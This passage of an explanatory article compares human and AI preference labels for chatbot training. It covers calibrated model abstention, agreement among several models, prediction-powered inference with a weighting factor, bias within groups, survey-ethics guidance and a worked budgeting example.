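| AI labels corrected with a human sample | The company needs an average, such as a win rate, and not a correct label for every item | Scores for conference papers, where one model averaged 1.46 points above the reviewers |
| People throughout | A group has to make the decision itself, the AI labels contain almost no information, or the project is small | Whether a health answer omits something important, where models did little better than guessing |

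### What an error costs

Suppose a contractor's label matches the user's choice 75 percent of the time and an AI label does so 70 percent of the time. If each contractor label costs $2 more, 100 of them cost an extra $200 and avoid five errors, or $40 per error avoided. Few companies would pay $40 to avoid a wrong choice between two birthday messages, but many would if the choice were between two answers about medication. This calculation understates the harm from AI labels if their errors are biased in one direction, because training can magnify that bias.

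The choice also depends on how many labels a company needs. Checking one domain for a 5-point difference can take about 1,860 human labels, which is a small part of the budget for a company that needs 200,000. A company that needs only 2,000 might as well ask people for all of them.

Survey researchers give similar advice. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) say the amount of human review should depend on the risks, the team's resources and whether errors can be fixed before they affect conclusions. They consider periodic audits sufficient for low-risk work. They also want researchers to set the acceptable level of performance before using a model, which prevents a team from lowering its standard after a disappointing result.

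### Letting a model abstain

The simplest way to route items is by domain, using the benchmark results. But a model may label most programming pairs well and a minority badly, and in that case the company needs a way to find the bad ones. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let a model abstain when it is unsure, and use human labels to decide how sure it has to be:

1. People label a random sample of pairs, called the calibration set. The model labels the same pairs and gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1.
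2. The developer chooses a target, such as 90 percent agreement with the human majority, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10 percent.
3. The developer starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and looks only at the pairs on which the model's confidence is at least that high. From the number of disagreements with people, the developer calculates a cautious upper limit on the true rate of disagreement.
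4. If the limit is at most 10 percent, the developer lowers the threshold a little and repeats the calculation. The last threshold before the limit exceeds 10 percent becomes the rule.

The upper limit protects against a calibration set that, by chance, shows too little disagreement. If the model disagrees with people on 12 of 200 confident pairs, the observed rate is 6 percent and the upper limit is about 9 percent, so the threshold passes. With 16 disagreements, the observed rate of 8 percent would be low enough on its own, but the upper limit is about 11 percent, so the threshold fails.

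Jung and colleagues apply the procedure to three models in sequence. The small, cheap Mistral 7B labels the pairs on which its confidence is high enough and passes the rest to GPT-3.5, which does the same and passes what remains to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the pair gets no label, and a company could send it to people. The researchers tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using 500 pairs for calibration and repeating the test with 1,000 random splits of the data.

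| Rule | Share of pairs labeled | Tests that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every GPT-4 label | 100% | 0% |
| Accept GPT-4 labels with confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Calibrated series of three models | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The second rule uses the confidence score without calibrating it, and it missed the target more than half the time. The calibrated rule reached the target about as often as guaranteed but left 44 percent of the pairs without a label. On a subset of Chatbot Arena votes, with a lower target of 80 percent, the series of models labeled 79.1 percent of pairs, and the two cheaper models supplied 88.1 percent of those labels.

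The number of pairs the model can label depends on how accurate its confidence scores are. On the summaries, the probability that GPT-4 Turbo assigned to its own choice differed from actual agreement by an average of about 20 percentage points. Jung and colleagues reduced this gap to 4 points by prompting the model five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and averaging the results, so that confidence is low when the five answers disagree. They call this simulating annotators, but the name may overstate how much the model imitates particular people. The gap still fell to 8 points when they replaced the labels in the examples with random ones, so most of the improvement came from varying the prompt.

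The models in this test are now old, but the procedure works with any model. Its guarantee covers only agreement with the majority, averaged over all the pairs the model labels, so it could hold even if the model does badly on a small domain or misses a minority's views. The calibration pairs also have to come from the same pool as the pairs the company will label later.

When the model is confidently wrong, no person sees the error, so a company should also send people a small random share of the pairs the model is sure about, perhaps 2 percent.

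### When several models agree

A company can also ask several models to judge each pair and send people the pairs on which the models disagree. Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, used a version of this rule to build training data for a system that scores grammar corrections. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 compared pairs of corrected sentences, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which all three models chose the same sentence.

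To check the rule, four people judged 50 pairs with unanimous AI labels and 50 with split labels. Agreement among at least three of them counted as a human consensus.

| | Unanimous models | Split models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a human consensus | 31 of 50 (62%) | 19 of 50 (38%) |
| AI label matches the consensus | 24 of 31 (77.4%) | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

In the first row, people agreed with each other more often on the pairs where the models agreed, and a difference this large would be unusual by chance. The second row shows a difference in the same direction, but it covers so few pairs that chance could explain it.

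When all the models make the same error, no rule based on their votes can detect it. Seven of the 31 unanimous labels went against the human consensus. In a larger comparison with existing human judgments, each model matched people between 75.5 and 80.5 percent of the time. If the three models' errors had been independent, their unanimous labels would have been right about 98 percent of the time. The actual figure was 83.1 percent, which suggests that the models share many of their errors, though mistakes in the human labels may account for part of the shortfall.

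Agreement among models can also hide real disagreement among people. The four people reached no consensus on 38 percent of the pairs where the three models agreed. A company that treats these labels as settled will train its model on preferences that some users don't share.

Ryu and colleagues discarded the split pairs, which is cheaper than routing but leaves fewer close calls in the training data. Routing keeps those pairs, but each one needs several human labels for a reliable verdict. One label per pair may be enough to train a reward model, because the model learns from many similar pairs together.

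Human labels can replace the AI labeler's on hard items, and they can also improve the labeler. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human-verified labels guide language models through repeated rounds of labeling further pairs.

### Correcting an average

Sometimes a company doesn't need a correct label for every pair. Suppose it wants to know how often users prefer a new version of its chatbot (response A) to the old one (response B). Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines many AI labels with a few human ones to estimate this share:

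1. The AI model labels 10,000 randomly chosen pairs and prefers A in 62 percent of them.
2. The company draws another 400 pairs at random from the same pool, and both users and the model label them. Users prefer A in 53 percent, the model in 61 percent.
3. On these paired items the model is 8 points too favorable to A. The company subtracts the error from the large sample: 62 − 8 = 54 percent.

The result is no longer biased by the model's preference for A, but it is only as precise as the estimate of the model's error. That precision depends on how often the model and the users disagree on individual pairs. An 8-point difference could come from 96 disagreements, with the model favoring A in 64 and B in 32, or from 40 disagreements, with the model favoring A in 36 and B in 4.

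With 96 disagreements, or 24 percent of the 400 pairs, the difference between the two labels has a variance of 0.24 − 0.08² = 0.234. The standard error combines the uncertainty from both samples:

√(0.234 / 400 + 0.236 / 10,000) ≈ 0.025

That is a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone give √(0.53 × 0.47 / 400), which is also 2.5 points, so the 10,000 AI labels add almost no precision. With 10 percent disagreement, the standard error falls to 1.6 points. Human labels alone would need a sample about 2.4 times as large to be that precise.

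The company can do better by giving the AI labels less weight. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, write the general estimate as follows:

estimate = λ × (AI average, large sample) + (human average − λ × AI average, paired sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI labels. The company can use the paired items to estimate the value in between that minimizes the standard error.

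| | 24% disagreement | 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error with λ = 1 | 2.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Value of the 400 human labels with λ = 1 | 410 | 970 |
| Best λ | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Standard error with the best λ | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Value of the 400 human labels with the best λ | 540 | 1,070 |
| Highest possible value, with unlimited AI labels | 550 | 1,150 |

The rows on value show how many human labels would give the same precision without the model. With the best weights, the estimates are 53.5 and 53.8 percent instead of 54.

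### The limit on savings

The last row of the table follows from a simple formula. If human and AI labels correlate at ρ across pairs, and AI labels cost nothing, this method can multiply the value of the human labels by at most:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Doubling the value of the human answers takes a correlation of about 0.71, and quadrupling it takes 0.87. Few of the comparisons with individual people come close to either figure. The answers of Suchecki and Florès's simulated survey respondents correlated with the real person's at 0.28 at best, which would make 100 human answers worth at most 109. DeepSeek's scores for conference papers correlated with reviewers' scores at up to 0.42, which would make 100 human scores worth at most 121.

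A better model can't always raise the limit, because people disagree with each other. If users split 70 to 30 on every pair, in favor of A as often as B, even a model that always picks the majority's choice has a correlation of only 0.4 with a random user's labels. At that correlation, 400 human labels combined with the model's are worth only as much as 476 human labels alone. So a company can expect only modest savings on questions of taste, even from an excellent model.

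The results of Krsteski and colleagues fit this expectation. They estimated three averages: how many calories Americans eat in a day, how people compare their standard of living with their parents', and how well they think Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Four fairly small models answered as people who had been described to them, using four methods. Without correction, the estimates were off by 35 to 86 percent on average, depending on the method. Correction with 100 human answers and the best λ reduced the average error to between 2.8 and 5.4 percent.

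That improvement came mostly from the human answers. The best λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, depending on the question, so the corrected estimates relied mainly on people, and a plain average of the 100 human answers would have had no systematic bias either. The models made the estimates slightly more precise, equivalent to adding between 1 and 7 percent more human answers on average, and 14 percent in the best case. Setting λ to 1 made the estimates less precise, equivalent to losing between 32 and 43 percent of the human answers. The gain from using the models also shrank as the human sample grew.

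The researchers also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers between training the model and correcting it, since the same answers can't safely be used for both. On the calorie question, the error was lowest when 20 percent went to training and the rest to correction. A company that used all its human labels to improve the AI labeler would be unable to measure the errors that remain.

### Individual labels and groups

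Prediction-powered inference corrects the average but doesn't change the 10,000 AI labels. In the example, the company knows that the model chose A about 8 percentage points too often, but not which labels are wrong. If it trains a reward model on all these labels, the reward model will learn the same bias toward A.

A single correction for the whole population can also be wrong for some groups. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to the calorie estimates, the error fell for six of seven groups but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women. If the model overstates one group's liking for A by 12 points and another's by 4, subtracting 8 from both leaves each estimate 4 points off. A company that needs accurate estimates for a particular group needs enough paired labels from that group to estimate a separate correction.

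Some methods adjust individual labels, for instance by lowering the score of a long response to offset a model's preference for length. This can make the labels less accurate if people also prefer longer responses. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested such an adjustment on machine-written summaries, where longer summaries also tended to get higher human scores. The AI judge found 52 percent of the best summaries before the adjustment and 43 percent after it. The share fell because the adjustment removed information about length that helped predict the human scores, though the test covered only 20 articles. The adjustment helped on another dataset, where longer responses did not get better human labels. A company should therefore correct a model's preference for length only to the extent that it exceeds its users' own.

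### Carrying a result to a new task

Because benchmarks are expensive, a company that has one for cooking may want to rely on it for gardening. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, examine this kind of reasoning in behavioral science, where researchers often show that a model reproduces people's behavior in one experiment and then use it in place of people in a related one. They argue that a match in the first experiment can't rule out systematic errors in the second, however similar the two look.

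In a comparison by Cui and colleagues, models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects in 156 published studies, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. A researcher who checked only the experiments where people had shown an effect would have thought the models very accurate, and would then have believed many effects that people had not shown.

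Every benchmark uses the items people labeled to draw conclusions about the items they didn't. When the labeled items are a random sample from the same pool as the rest, the company can calculate how far off its conclusions are likely to be. It can't do this when it extends results from cooking to gardening.

Hullman and colleagues still see a use for uncorrected simulations in exploration, where a mistake does little harm because people will test the result later. A company could use AI labels to narrow twenty versions of a system prompt down to three, then ask users to compare the three. For a claim that will not be tested later, such as "users prefer the new version", the researchers recommend combining human and AI data statistically, as prediction-powered inference does. They caution that this approach has its own conditions and may save little when human behavior varies a lot.

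The AAPOR task force reaches similar conclusions about survey practice. Rothschild and colleagues rate synthetic respondents the riskiest of the main AI uses they consider. They advise researchers to test a model on every new task, include at least some human respondents even when a model supplies most of the answers, and not rely on language models alone to evaluate other language models. They also observe that AI labeling of survey answers has spread quickly with comparatively little scrutiny, although it directly affects the results.

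In June 2026 AAPOR's members wrote several of these ideas into *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). Under the code, a person remains a participant when a parent, guardian or other proxy provides the information, but an AI-generated response doesn't count as a participant. Members may not describe AI-generated data as a "poll" or "survey", and they must disclose what AI did, how people checked it, and how many human responses they collected. The code doesn't bind chatbot developers, but a developer who publishes a win rate could follow the same rules. For example, the claim "Users preferred the new version 62 percent of the time" would be false if no user had compared the versions.

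### One project from start to finish

Suppose the company with the chatbot needs 50,000 preference labels to train its next version: 30,000 for cooking, 17,500 for programming and 2,500 for personal messages. Human labels cost $2 each, and AI labels cost less than a cent.

The company wants labels that show which response its users would choose, so it asks the model to answer as the user who wrote the prompt would. It also decides in advance that the model's rate of agreement with that user can be at most 5 percentage points lower than a second user's.

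For the benchmark, two users label each of 750 pairs per domain, which takes 4,500 labels and costs $9,000. The company treats the first user's choice as the standard.

| | Cooking | Programming | Personal messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second user matches the first | 86% | 83% | 70% |
| Model matches the first | 85% | 80% | 55% |
| Model's shortfall | 1 point | 3 points | 15 points |
| Largest plausible shortfall | 4.3 points | 6.3 points | 18.3 points |

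The last row adds a margin of 3.3 points for chance, assuming the model and the second user differ on 30 percent of pairs. The company could have used the alternative annotator test, but this comparison matches the limit the company set.

For cooking, the company uses AI labels alone for all 30,000 pairs. Even the largest plausible shortfall is under 5 points. The company also checks the direction of the errors and finds that the model chose the longer response in 59 percent of pairs, compared with 58 percent for users.

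For programming, the shortfall might exceed 5 points, so the company tries routing and looks for a confidence threshold. It sets the target at 80 percent agreement with a single user, because two users agree only 83 percent of the time and 90 percent would be unrealistic. At the threshold it finds, 450 of the 750 pairs qualify for model labeling, and the model's label differs from the user's on 72 of them, or 16 percent. The cautious upper limit on that rate is about 18 percent, below the 20 percent the target allows, so the threshold passes. The model labels the 60 percent of pairs that meet the threshold, and users label the other 7,000.

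**Personal messages: people throughout.** The model is barely better than guessing, and 2,500 human labels cost only $5,000.

In total the company buys 14,000 human labels for $28,000, including the benchmark. Having people label all 50,000 pairs would have cost $100,000.

After training, the company uses correction to evaluate the new version against the old one, with an AI judge unrelated to the model that labeled the training data. Suppose the results match the earlier example with 24 percent disagreement. The AI labels alone show a 62 percent preference for the new version, and because there are 10,000 of them, that figure looks accurate to within 1 point. The corrected estimate is 53.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 49 to 58, so the company can't yet say that users prefer the new version. Doubling the human sample to 800 would cost another $800 and narrow the interval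 to about 3 points on either side, which might settle the question.

The check needs repeating because providers can update a model without notice, users change, and the chatbot's responses change with every round of training. Rothschild and colleagues recommend rerunning the AI system on a fixed reference set at regular intervals. The company has the model relabel the same 500 of its benchmark pairs every month.

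Some labels will change by chance. In one test in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, GPT-4o mini reversed 8 percent of its verdicts when asked again with its usual randomness. The company therefore first measures how often labels change without an update. If 4 percent usually change and 15 percent change after an update, the labeler no longer behaves as it did when tested, so the company repeats the benchmark before using new labels.

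The pairs and human labels in the fixed set stay the same, so the company can't use it to detect changes in what users want or in the responses they see. To detect those changes, it also asks users to label 200 new cooking pairs each month. With 200 pairs, it would probably detect an 8-point fall in agreement but not a 3-point one, so it also looks at several months together. The company repeats the full benchmark when it changes the labeling prompt, opens the chatbot to a new country or language, or trains a version whose responses differ clearly from those in the original pairs.
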